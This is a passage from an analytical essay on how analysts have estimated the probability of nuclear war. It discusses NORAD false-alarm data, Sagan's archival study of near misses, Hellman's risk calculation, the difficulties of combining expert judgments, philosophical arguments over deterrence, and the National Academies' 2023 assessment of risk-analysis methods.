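P(war from an accidental explosion) = P(explosion) × P(war, if one happens)

Suppose the chance of an accidental explosion is one in 1,000 a year. If such an explosion would lead to war one time in 100, the risk of war from this cause is one in 100,000 a year. If it happened in the middle of a crisis, the chance of it leading to war might be one in five. Sandia's engineers had no special knowledge of how likely an explosion was to lead to war. That depends on what governments would decide, as Schelling had insisted in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

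The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, describes how an explosion or a false alarm might lead to a war that nobody wants. One side raises its alert level while it checks what has happened. The other side notices and raises its own, which seems to confirm the first side's fear. Each response is a reasonable precaution, so a safety engineer looking at only one country's equipment would find nothing wrong.

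### NORAD's false alarms

False alarms had an advantage over explosions and wars as evidence because they were far more numerous. Michael Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, had obtained NORAD's figures under the Freedom of Information Act. The figures showed hundreds of false alarms a year, including an average of about one a year serious enough to change the alert status of American forces.

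*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a master's thesis by Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives yearly counts of the conferences held to evaluate warnings of a possible attack. When a sensor reported something that might be an attack, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference to evaluate it. If the threat still seemed possible, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. A third conference would have brought in the president.

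| Year | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Wallace and colleagues used NORAD's data to estimate that, if the superpowers would launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Whether this is plausible depends on which alarms one counts. If dangerous alarms follow a Poisson process, as Richardson thought outbreaks of war did, and average one a year, the chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis is only about 8%, and a crisis would have to last more than eight months for the chance to reach 50%. But at the 1983 rate, officers would hold about 21 of the lower-level conferences in 30 days. If one in 30 of these lasted long enough to be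 dangerous, the chance of a dangerous alarm would be about 50%. An estimate as high as theirs for a crisis of about 30 days therefore has to assume that some alarms officers would dismiss in peacetime could be fatal in a crisis.

Wallace thought a crisis would change how officers treated alarms because leaders would already expect an attack. They would also have less than a minute to decide if missiles were launched from nearby submarines or from West Germany. Linn Sennott, the mathematician among the three, also studied overlapping alarms, since a second warning that arrives before officers have dismissed the first can look like confirmation. If conferences last five minutes each and occur at the 1983 rate, the chance of at least one overlap in 30 days is about 5%.

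Marsh had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Brian Crissey, the computer scientist on the team. They had counted every display conference as a false alarm, but NORAD used the term only for a display that wrongly showed missiles heading for territory it defended. She attributed the steep rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and changes in the Joint Chiefs' rules for calling a conference, rather than to a decline in the system. She also objected to models in which a warning that lasted too long led automatically to a launch, because people checked the data at every stage and only the president could order retaliation.

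This is a good criticism of using the raw counts, but it is less persuasive about the people. Wallace said that someone with a minute to decide would follow standard procedures and do no better than a computer. Marsh's own timings partly support him. She estimated that a president might have about 20 minutes to respond to missiles launched from the Soviet Union, but only two and a half minutes, and possibly none, if they came from submarines near the American coast.

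Marsh then estimated how long the United States could expect to wait for an accidental war. If it launched on a warning from one type of sensor, the wait could be as short as a year, because there had been six serious false alarms in six years. This assumed that the president would act on a doubtful warning. If policy required two types of sensor to agree, such as satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that track it, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch a counterattack. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is:

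27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.005%

The expected wait is then at least 19,467 years. The 20,000-fold difference comes from a change in policy, since the equipment and false alarms are the same.

Her second figure assumes that the two alarms would be independent. If just one alarm in 1,000 had a cause that triggered both systems, such as an unexpected rocket launch, the expected wait would fall to about 950 years. The figure also assumes peacetime. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler write in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* that in a crisis, a warning from one type of sensor could be enough for a high-confidence assessment, and officers would treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack if they presumed the enemy had caused it. The requirement for two warnings would then give much less protection, at a time when leaders would be most ready to believe a warning. Marsh and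 Wallace could both have been roughly right, since her estimate was for peacetime and his was for a crisis.

### What people did when the alarms went off

Four false alarms in late 1979 and early 1980 attracted international attention. On 9 November 1979 a computer tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into NORAD's live warning system, and screens at several command posts showed a large number of incoming missiles. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip had put false missile counts into the test messages that NORAD continually sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked.

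The Soviet Union had a comparable failure on 26 September 1983, during the war scare and weeks after it shot down the South Korean airliner. The Arms Control Association recounts that a newly installed warning system reported a small salvo of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later said that he broke protocol by not passing on the alert, because "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

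These cases count against Wallace's view that people under pressure would behave like software. Petrov had very little time and departed from his instructions. American officers showed similar judgment earlier. In a 1962 newspaper report quoted by Goldstein and Miller, the head of Strategic Air Command said he had not alerted the president to one warning because he suspected a signal failure. But NORAD's officers were not in a crisis in 1979, and they could check with stations that were working properly. Petrov also could not have used the same reasoning to dismiss the warning if the faulty system had shown 500 missiles.

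If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. Nobody can say how often either would have happened. There also seems to be no public series of Soviet false alarms comparable to NORAD's. This gap is serious because, as Podvig (2025) points out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet arsenal at its peak had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice.

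### Sagan's test

Whether these episodes were reassuring depended partly on a dispute about organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly linked that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts.

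Scholars at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They attributed this to constant training, backups for people and equipment, a habit of learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. On this view, known as high reliability theory, a false alarm that officers caught in a few minutes was evidence that the system worked.

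Scott Sagan tested the two theories against American military archives in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear forces seemed a hard case for Perrow's theory, because they had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backups, and no accidental war had occurred. If high reliability theory was right, the archives should contain few dangerous incidents, and commanders should have learned from those that occurred.

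One of the many incidents Sagan found occurred on 25 October 1962, during the missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and sabotage alarms went off across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, signalling fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights. Safety measures, including the fence, the guard and the alarm, had led to the mistaken order.

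Two days later, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, quotes Sagan's conclusion that "the only nuclear weapons control mechanism remaining was the discipline of the individual pilots". Because of the crisis, the Air Force had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, and this preparation for war weakened the safeguards against an accident.

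In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber served partly as a backup to the radar, to check whether it still existed if contact with it failed. If one of the bombs had exploded with enough force, the radar and the bomber would have been lost together, much as they would in a Soviet attack, so the accident could also have caused a false warning.

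Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that commanders often treated a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked, and that people had career reasons to hide mistakes. La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never claimed any organisation could avoid accidents forever, and doubted that the two theories were rivals. Their objection has some merit, because an organisation can have many small failures and still be very good at stopping them. Sagan's archival evidence refutes the idea that the system was nearly free of dangerous errors, but it does not show what fraction of those errors would have ended in war, and neither theory gives a figure.

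### Hellman's calculation

In 1985 Hellman argued in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* that nuclear war was a mathematical certainty as long as any risk persisted, but he gave no yearly figure. In March 2008 he published a calculation of the risk in an engineering society's magazine. To keep the task manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. The figures below come from his restatement in a 2012 Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

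| Step | Basis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis | Three events in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | One of the three | 1/3 |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | Participants' opinions, adjusted | 10% to 50% |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | Hellman's judgment | 10% to 50% |

The three events were the American missiles in Turkey, which led to the crisis of 1962; Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives a 2% chance of a major Cuban crisis each year. Adding the third step gives a 0.2% to 1% yearly chance of nuclear use, and adding the fourth gives a 0.02% to 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale war. Over 42 years, the last range gives a cumulative probability of about 1% to 19%.

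*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news article about this calculation, lists only the first three steps. A reader who multiplied them would get the risk of nuclear use and might mistake it for the risk of an all-out war. Hellman's own comparison from 2008 matches the lower range. He wrote that living under nuclear deterrence was as dangerous as having 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants around one's home. He assumed that a modern plant has at most a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year.

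The calculation looks more detailed than it is. In the first two steps the number of initiating events cancels out:

(3 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 3) = 1 ÷ 50

Hellman's 2% depends only on there having been one such crisis in 50 years, so he would have obtained the same figure with six initiating events or twenty. He suggested that 1% or 4% would also be defensible, but by the usual statistical standard, a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. The rate also comes from the place where the worst crisis happened to occur, so Berlin and the Middle East would not necessarily each add a similar amount.

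For the third step, Hellman began with the participants' estimates, which ran from Bundy's 1% to 50%, the top of Kennedy's range. He raised the lower end to 10% because Bundy and Dillon had not known about the nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield weapons in Cuba. This is defensible, but it multiplies the lowest result by ten. Hellman also recognised that Kennedy might have meant full-scale war. If so, the fourth step counts the same uncertainty twice, and the risk of full-scale war should be 0.2% to 1% a year.

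He described his result as a lower bound because it left out every crisis that did not involve Cuba. It would be one if the four inputs were correct, but an exaggerated chance of escalation could raise the estimate by more than leaving out other paths to war lowers it.

By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. He reasoned that an annual risk of 10% was almost certainly too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years at that level would be less than one in 500. A risk of 0.1% seemed too low, because it implied that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That left about 1% a year, meaning between 0.3% and 3%. He credited Scouras with pointing out that this approach suited an initial estimate better than a long chain of probabilities.

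Sixty years of peace are strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but not against 0.1%, which they slightly favour over 1%, as do the 42 peaceful years of the Cold War. Hellman rejected 0.1% because of the near misses and because it seemed implausible to him and to most of the roughly 1,000 people he had polled informally. In 2022 he compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, which is about 1.1% a year with a six-chambered revolver. He thought the war had raised this to one game a year, or about 17%.

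### More complete models

In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler published a more detailed model of one path to nuclear war, in which a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch missiles in the mistaken belief that it was retaliating. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Their model combines how often false alarms occur, how likely the two countries are to be in a crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch when an alarm comes.

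The risk depends on how often leaders receive alarms they take seriously and how likely they are to launch in response, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is one such alarm a year in calm periods, and a leader would launch in response to one in 10,000. The risk is then 0.01% a year. Suppose also that the two countries are in crisis 2% of the time, and that such alarms then arrive at a rate of ten a year, which adds 0.2 alarms in an average year. If leaders in a crisis would launch in response to one in 20, crises add 1% a year, a hundred times the risk in calm periods, but they add only 0.01% if leaders would launch in response to one in 2,000.

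The model uses good data on alarms but has very little on whether leaders would launch, and changing the launch probability can change the result a hundredfold. The model is still better than a single guess at the whole risk because it shows which policies might help. Barrett and colleagues, like Wallace, count an unresolved display conference as a sign of attack when it occurs in a crisis. Better communications that let officers resolve such conferences faster would therefore reduce the risk, whatever the exact probability of a launch.

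Baum and colleagues expanded the model in 2018 to cover every path to nuclear war they could identify. Their 14 scenarios have two main branches. In one, a state intends to strike first, perhaps after a crisis or a conventional war escalates. In the other, a state strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. A technical fault, a human error, a military exercise or an accidental explosion might create that false belief, so the model separates accidents from the wars they might cause.

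They also collected 60 historical incidents, including the use of nuclear weapons in 1945. But they did not calculate a probability, because they thought the result would rest on considerable guesswork and probably be badly wrong. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. One group of researchers argued in 2014 that many came very close, while Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

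Small disagreements about how dangerous each incident was have a large effect on the estimated total risk. If each of the 59 incidents that did not end in nuclear war had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one nuclear war was about 6%. If each had a one in 100 chance, it was about 45%. Bennett notes that the list of close calls is incomplete because some records remain secret, so the known cases can help set a lower bound on the risk. Setting that bound still requires someone to judge how dangerous each incident was.

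### Crises and cooling pumps

Hellman concedes that a cooling pump usually either works or fails, whereas a crisis can be more or less severe and depends heavily on people. Scouras thinks this is the main weakness of the method. Analysts cannot list in advance everything a person might do, and people, unlike pumps, adapt after a failure. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after 1962, and NORAD changed its procedures after 1980. Scouras cites an elaborate American assessment of bioterrorism that used this method and that a National Academy of Sciences report criticised as fundamentally flawed.

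Some of Hellman's inputs are opinions that could easily be mistaken for measurements. He suggests about a 25% chance that the Soviet submarine B-59 would have fired its torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. For a 1999 confrontation between NATO and Russian troops in Kosovo, he suggests a rough 50% chance that a British general would have obeyed a risky order, because the American general who gave it thought the risk worth taking and the British general did not. One disagreement between two people is very little evidence of how often a third would agree with either. Multiplying several such figures also compounds their errors.

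A model can also leave out a scenario that nobody outside a government knows about. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had built a system for retaliating even if an attack killed its leaders, which Western writers later called Dead Hand. Wallace and his colleagues could not have included it in 1986, because the West learned of it only after the Cold War. A later RAND paper treats the possibility of Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as a separate path to war.

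Defenders of the method reply that even an order-of-magnitude estimate can settle some arguments. Hellman suspects that most people would not accept more than a 0.01% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year. The lowest figure in his 2008 range is 0.02%, so by that standard the risk is unacceptable even at the low end. Scouras adds that a careful analysis would be useful even if it found that experts could not rule out either a high or a low risk, because it would undermine confidence that the risk is low.

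That reply works only if the low end of the range is low enough. If Hellman had kept Bundy's 1% for the third step instead of raising it to 10%, his lowest estimate of the risk of full-scale war would have been 0.002% a year, well within what he thinks people would accept. The order of magnitude therefore depends on how much weight to give one man's recollection of a single crisis, which is a question for historians and psychologists as much as for engineers.

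The case for using the method to reduce the risk is stronger. The Concorde's tyres needed attention whatever the exact chance of a crash. Iklé could likewise recommend locks on nuclear weapons without knowing how likely an unauthorised explosion was, or whether one would start a war, because a lock that did not stop a legitimate order would make both the explosion and a resulting war less likely.

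## Whether anyone could be an expert on the whole question

Most decisions about nuclear weapons were more complicated than adding a lock. A new missile might affect how often crises occurred, how leaders behaved in them and how much time they had to check a warning, and nobody had studied all three. Each profession tended to estimate the part it knew, treat it as decisive, and judge the others as any well-read person might. Snow did this with plutonium, NSC 68 with Soviet bomb production, and Wallace and his colleagues with false alarms.

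This may be partly professional vanity, but it also follows from how the probabilities combine. If a nuclear war requires a crisis, then fighting, then a decision to use nuclear weapons, the three probabilities multiply, so halving any one of them halves the risk. A specialist in any of the three can truthfully say that the danger depends on his subject, as long as he treats the other two as fixed. This is partly why Snow and Wohlstetter failed to address each other's arguments, since Snow was counting weapons and Wohlstetter was asking whether they would survive an attack.

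Opponents could each be right about one component of the risk and still not know which of them was right about war. According to Scoblic, doves in the 1980s were convinced that Reagan's arms build-up would cause a nuclear war, while hawks were certain that only the build-up would prevent one. Suppose there had been a 10% chance of a serious crisis each year and a 2% chance that it would become a nuclear war, for an annual risk of 0.2%. If the build-up made Soviet leaders more cautious, it might halve the chance of a crisis, as hawks hoped. If it also made crises more tense and tripled the chance of escalation, as doves feared, the annual risk would rise to 0.3%. If it instead raised the chance of escalation by only half, the risk would fall to 0.15%. The National Academies committee reported in 2023 that experts still disagreed about whether buying more nuclear weapons or building missile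 defences increases the danger.

### Multiplying, adding and dependence

Small errors in the components can produce a large error in the result. If three specialists each estimated one component of a single route to war, and each figure was three times too high, multiplying them would give a probability 27 times too high.

| Component | True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis occurs in a given year | 10% | 30% |
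| The crisis leads to fighting between the superpowers | 10% | 30% |
| The fighting becomes nuclear | 10% | 30% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The combined estimate is 27 times too high. Over 42 years, the true figures imply about a 4% chance of war, while the estimates imply about 68%. Yet being wrong by a factor of three is unremarkable on questions like these. Scoblic and the Samotsvety forecasters differed by more than that on how likely a nuclear war was to reach London.

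The result is this far off only because all three errors run in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, and each estimate were equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, they would partly cancel in three cases out of four, leaving the result wrong by a factor of three. A good reason to ask separate specialists is that errors are more likely to run in the same direction when one person supplies every figure, since someone who is alarmed about crises will probably be alarmed about escalation too.

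But different specialists may mean different things by the same word. Suppose a political scientist counts any superpower threat of force as a "crisis" and puts the chance of one at 30% a year. A strategist, who uses the word only for something as severe as Cuba in 1962, says that one crisis in ten would lead to fighting. If only a third of the political scientist's crises are that severe, and the milder ones never lead to fighting, multiplying the two figures makes the risk of fighting three times too high, even though both figures are correct.

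A war could also start in several ways, and each separate route adds to the total:

P(war by any route) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

When the probabilities of the separate causes of war are small, the total risk is almost equal to their sum. If escalation from a crisis has a 0.1% chance of causing a war each year, a false alarm 0.05%, a third country 0.03% and an unauthorised launch 0.02%, the total is about 0.2%. A strategist who studied only escalation and estimated it perfectly would report half the true risk, and one who overestimated it by a factor of two would get the total right by luck.

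The National Academies committee advised analysts to include every class of scenario they can imagine, to avoid underestimating the risk. It also warned that its own seven classes overlap and do not cover every scenario. If a bomb exploded by accident and a government mistook the explosion for an attack, the resulting war would fall into both the accidental and the misinformed classes. An analyst who added the probabilities of the two classes would count that war twice, but dropping either class would leave out other wars.

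Dependence between components is harder to handle. Multiplying the overall chance of a crisis by the overall chance of a false alarm gives the chance of both only if alarms are no more common in crises than at other times. Suppose that in an average week the superpowers have a 2% chance of being in a crisis and a 2% chance of a serious false alarm, and that leaders who received such an alarm during a crisis would launch 5% of the time. Multiplying the three figures gives a risk of 0.002% a week, or about 0.1% a year.

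Now suppose that alarms are ten times as common during crises, because more forces are moving and officers treat ambiguous signals more seriously. The chance of an alarm in a crisis week is then 20%, and the risk is about 1% a year. The overall alarm rate can still be 2% a week if alarms are slightly rarer in calm weeks. The political scientist's figure for crises, the engineer's figure for alarms and the strategist's figure for launches would all be exactly what they were before, but the risk would be ten times higher. The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given the steps before it:

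P(war) = P(crisis) × P(alarm, given a crisis) × P(launch, given both)

The National Academies recommends this method, and the mathematics is simple, but it is hard to find someone who knows the middle term. An engineer has years of alarm records, but almost all come from calm periods, and a historian of crises has no particular reason to know how radar operators behave.

Dependence can also mean that improving one part of the system increases the overall risk. The National Academies points out that a more sensitive detector may also produce more false alarms, so an engineer who made NORAD's satellites less likely to miss a real attack might have made a mistaken launch more likely. Hellman's chain of four multiplied probabilities accounts for some of this dependence by making the third step conditional on a crisis, but anyone estimating that step still has to consider equipment and leaders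 together.

### What a group knows

A panel might collectively know every component even if no individual does. The report on Senator Lugar's 2005 survey made this case for its respondents, who as a group had enormous experience of diplomacy, military affairs, arms inspection and intelligence. Scouras agrees that each was an expert in some aspect of nuclear policy but doubts that anyone is an expert on all the factors involved. He thinks the survey confused the expertise the group would have as a whole, if it could reach a consensus, with the sum of its members' individual expertise.

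Suppose each of the three specialists in the earlier example now knows the correct figure for his own component, 10%, but guesses 30% for the other two. Asked for the probability of nuclear war, all three answer 0.9%. This is nine times too high, although between them they know the correct figure for every component. Averaging their answers or showing them each other's doesn't help, because the answers are already the same. Asking each for only his own figure and multiplying the three gives the correct 0.1%.

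Scouras and the National Academies committee therefore both recommend dividing the question into smaller ones that different experts can answer with more authority. RAND's Delphi study asked its panel directly for the probability of a major war. It asked separately how such a war would start, but put that question to the whole panel too.

Someone must still choose the parts of the question and combine the answers. The statistician Jane Booker calls the problem "ill-posed, data-sparse, multifaceted", and suggests that experts help structure it as well as supply the numbers. Scouras compares the person who combines the evidence to a juror, who must weigh conflicting testimony with little guidance from the judge. This person comes closest to being an expert on the whole question, but their expertise is in handling other people's evidence. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), Scouras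 reports that his conversations with Hellman raised the possibility that neither scientists and engineers nor specialists in national security and risk analysis were fully prepared for the job.

A good method also needs some way to tell which experts to trust. The National Academies describes one developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. He asks experts "seed questions" whose answers are known or soon will be, then gives more weight to those who do well and often none to some of the others. The method has worked in fields from volcanology to banking, and it could identify reliable judges of equipment or radioactive fallout. But anyone using it to judge what a Soviet leader would decide in a crisis would have to assume that skill on the seed questions carries over.

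Experts' own statements of uncertainty are a poor guide to their accuracy. In one experiment, people were asked for ranges that the true value would fall outside only 2% of the time. It fell outside 41% of the time, and still did so 23% of the time after a round of feedback. The committee also cautioned against giving too much weight to seniority or access to secrets. An intelligence analyst may know a foreign government well without understanding its weapons.

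### The argument that no probability was available

Some philosophers concluded that trying to estimate the probability was a mistake. In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (2010, first published 1985), Robert Goodin argued that governments relying on deterrence were gambling, because nobody reliably knew the odds that it would fail. He thought they should ask what their policies made possible instead of guessing what was probable. If one superpower gave up its nuclear weapons, the two could not fight a nuclear war against each other, whatever the odds had been before.

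This argument is attractive because it needs no expert on the whole question. But unilateral disarmament would not rule out a one-sided nuclear attack, and a disarmed country might rebuild its weapons in a crisis, which could provoke such an attack. If possibility is all that counts, disarmament also looks unacceptable, because it makes a Soviet conquest possible. Goodin could reply, probably correctly, that an all-out nuclear war would be much worse than a conquest, but then the choice depends on comparing outcomes as well as on what is possible.

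*The Ethics of the Bomb*, a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine article on how students argued about deterrence, presents a choice between a small chance of a worse disaster and a larger chance of a milder one. The philosophers Douglas Lackey and Gregory Kavka asked how a government should choose when it could not measure those risks, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Lackey argued for unilateral nuclear disarmament on utilitarian grounds. He accepted that disarmament might make Soviet aggression or a one-sided strike more likely, but thought an all-out war would be so much worse that rough comparisons were enough to condemn deterrence.

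Kavka had proposed a different rule in 1980 for cases in which a person can say which of two disasters is more likely but cannot measure either probability. He argued that it is then reasonable to choose the policy that makes disaster less likely, even if it risks the worse disaster. He thought Soviet domination of a disarmed United States was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so his rule favoured keeping the weapons. In 1983 he published a reply to Lackey, "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament".

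In an invented example where the rules lead to different choices, deterrence carries a 2% chance of all-out war, with a loss of 100, while disarmament carries a 20% chance of Soviet domination, with a smaller loss.

| Rule | What the government must know | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | Which outcome is worst | Disarmament |
| Make disaster as unlikely as possible (Kavka) | Which outcomes are disasters, and which is less likely | Deterrence |
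| Minimise the average loss | Rough sizes of both probabilities and both losses | Disarmament if domination costs less than 10, otherwise deterrence |

Rules that require the government to know less also take less into account. The first rule would favour disarmament even if the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion. Kavka's would favour deterrence whether the harm of domination were rated 15 or 90, provided that it counted as a disaster. His rule also still requires some estimate of probabilities, because a government applying it has to judge how the Soviet Union would treat a disarmed America. That judgement is part of the original question, and nobody had direct evidence for it.

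McMahan (1986) set out an argument for American disarmament based on changes in probability. On this view, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. In the example above, disarmament removes a 2% risk of war but adds a 20% risk of domination, so it fails the condition. If the added risk were 3%, it would probably pass. The argument doesn't require exact odds, but someone has to know whether the two changes are of similar size.

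### Every policy implies some odds

The usual reply to people who think nobody can give a probability is that governments cannot avoid acting on one. Scoblic writes, "Every policy is a prediction." His example is the American programme to replace its nuclear weapons, which will produce the arsenal that today's officials think the country will need decades from now.

A decision can sometimes imply a limit on the probability of nuclear war. Suppose a government refuses to spend $100 million a year on a safety measure that it believes would cut the annual risk by a tenth. If it values avoiding a war at $10 trillion, the measure is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.01% a year. By refusing, the government acts as if the risk were lower than that, even if its officials say that the probability is unknowable. An official might have other reasons for rejecting the measure, such as doubting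 that it would work, so one decision rarely reveals a precise belief.

This reply rests on the subjective account of probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief rather than a property of the world. The National Academies credits the formal definition to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti. On this account, a person's probabilities show in the bets he would accept. Someone who thinks war has a 5% chance should be willing to pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if war comes. The bets must also be consistent. A person who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if war comes, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not, will lose 20 cents whatever happens. Savage showed that anyone whose choices follow certain rules of consistency acts as if he had a probability for every event, including events that have never happened.

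Daniel Ellsberg raised the best-known objection to those rules in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think there are more than 30. No single probability for black fits both choices. People seem to prefer known odds, and Ellsberg did not think this was foolish. His result gives some support to Goodin and Kavka, because a government might reasonably treat an unknown risk of war differently from a known risk of the same average size.

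Still, a government choosing between deterrence and disarmament does seem to need at least rough odds of nuclear war, as the subjective account holds. But under that account anyone can have a probability of nuclear war without being an expert, because the only requirement is consistency. One official who puts the risk at 1% a year and another who puts it at 0.001% can both be consistent without being well informed.

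Even a good estimate does not settle how much risk to accept. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who also served in government, writes in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* that there is no absolute answer, partly because the probabilities depend on how people respond to each other. He thinks present generations owe future ones roughly equal chances of survival, which does not require eliminating every risk.

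### The National Academies study

Hellman had called for several prestigious scientific bodies to estimate the failure rate of deterrence. His proposal eventually led Congress to order the National Academies study, but the study's task was narrower. The committee examined methods of risk analysis and did not estimate the risk itself. Its members included a retired naval officer, statisticians, engineers, a geophysicist, the psychologist Paul Slovic, and two people who had already written about the problem, Scott Sagan and James Scouras. Hellman was one of the outside reviewers.

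The first volume, published in 2023, has three overall conclusions. First, nuclear wars are so rare that there is little direct evidence for estimating their probability. Second, there are many scenarios, and they depend on many connected factors, including what the people involved believe and intend. Third, different methods suit different purposes. The National Academies added that expert judgment is often the only information available on some parts of the problem.

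Most earlier forecasters had tried to put a number on the overall risk of nuclear war. The National Academies committee wrote that, given the uncertainties, a specific figure "may have little or no policy relevance".

The committee found narrower questions more useful, such as how reliable a country's stockpile is or how likely a border detector is to register a given level of radiation. It also thought comparing the risk under different options may be more useful to a decision-maker than estimating the absolute risk.

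The second volume covers how the US government assesses these risks. Much of it is restricted, but the National Academies released a short public version in 2023 and a longer one in 2024. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk of nuclear war. Federal agencies assess the parts that concern them, which fits Scouras's observation that no single agency is responsible for the whole question. Officials told the committee they commonly relied on leaders' judgment informed by intelligence, or on worst-case and most-likely scenarios.

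According to the National Academies, the intelligence agencies, for long-standing reasons of oversight, do not analyse how an adversary's decisions interact with American plans. This interaction is central because what each side does in a crisis depends on what it sees the other doing. The committee concluded that the government could not analyse the many connected ways deterrence might fail and lead to nuclear use, and that developing the ability to do so would take time and money.

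The advice to compare options works well when a measure changes one component of the risk, or changes several in the same direction. A better lock or a clearer hotline probably reduces the risk, however high it is. The advice works less well for a larger arsenal or a missile defence, which may make one route to war less likely and another more likely. To know whether such a measure helps, an analyst must know roughly how much each route contributes to the total risk. That is most of the question the committee thought too uncertain to answer with a single number.

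## Which claims held up

The National Academies committee doubted that a single number for the whole risk would be very useful. People had by then been offering such numbers for seventy years, and because the Cold War has ended, we can compare them with what happened. The table lists the main estimates and the constant annual probability each implies. For the Cuban missile crisis, the last column spreads the risk of that crisis over the 42 years from 1949 to 1991. For Snow, it treats "certainty" as a probability of at least 95%.

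| Whose estimate | Date | Event | As stated | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer | 1953 | War, for an insurance scheme | 10% a year | 10% |
| Snow | 1960 | Some bombs explode, if there is no test agreement | Certain within 10 years | 26% or more |
| RAND consensus | Early 1960s | War, not defined | 1% a year | 1% |
| Kennedy | 1962, published 1965 | War with the Soviet Union over Cuba | 33% to 50% in one crisis | 1.0% to 1.6% |
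| RAND's Delphi panel | 1964 | Another major war | 10% in 10 years | 1.0% |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1970 | War, not defined | 0.5% a year (median) | 0.5% |
| Office of Civil Defense | 1970 | War, not defined | 1% a year (median) | 1% |
| Five Harvard and MIT specialists | 1974–75 | Some nuclear wars | Likely within 25 years | 2.7% to 5.4% |
| FEMA | 1983 | Nuclear attack | 0.1% a year or less | 0.1% or less |
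| Bundy | 1988 | Nuclear war over Cuba | Up to 1% in one crisis | Up to 0.02% |
| Hellman | 2008 | Full-scale nuclear war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Lundgren | 2013 | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 44% or 61% in 44 years | 1.3% or 2.1% |

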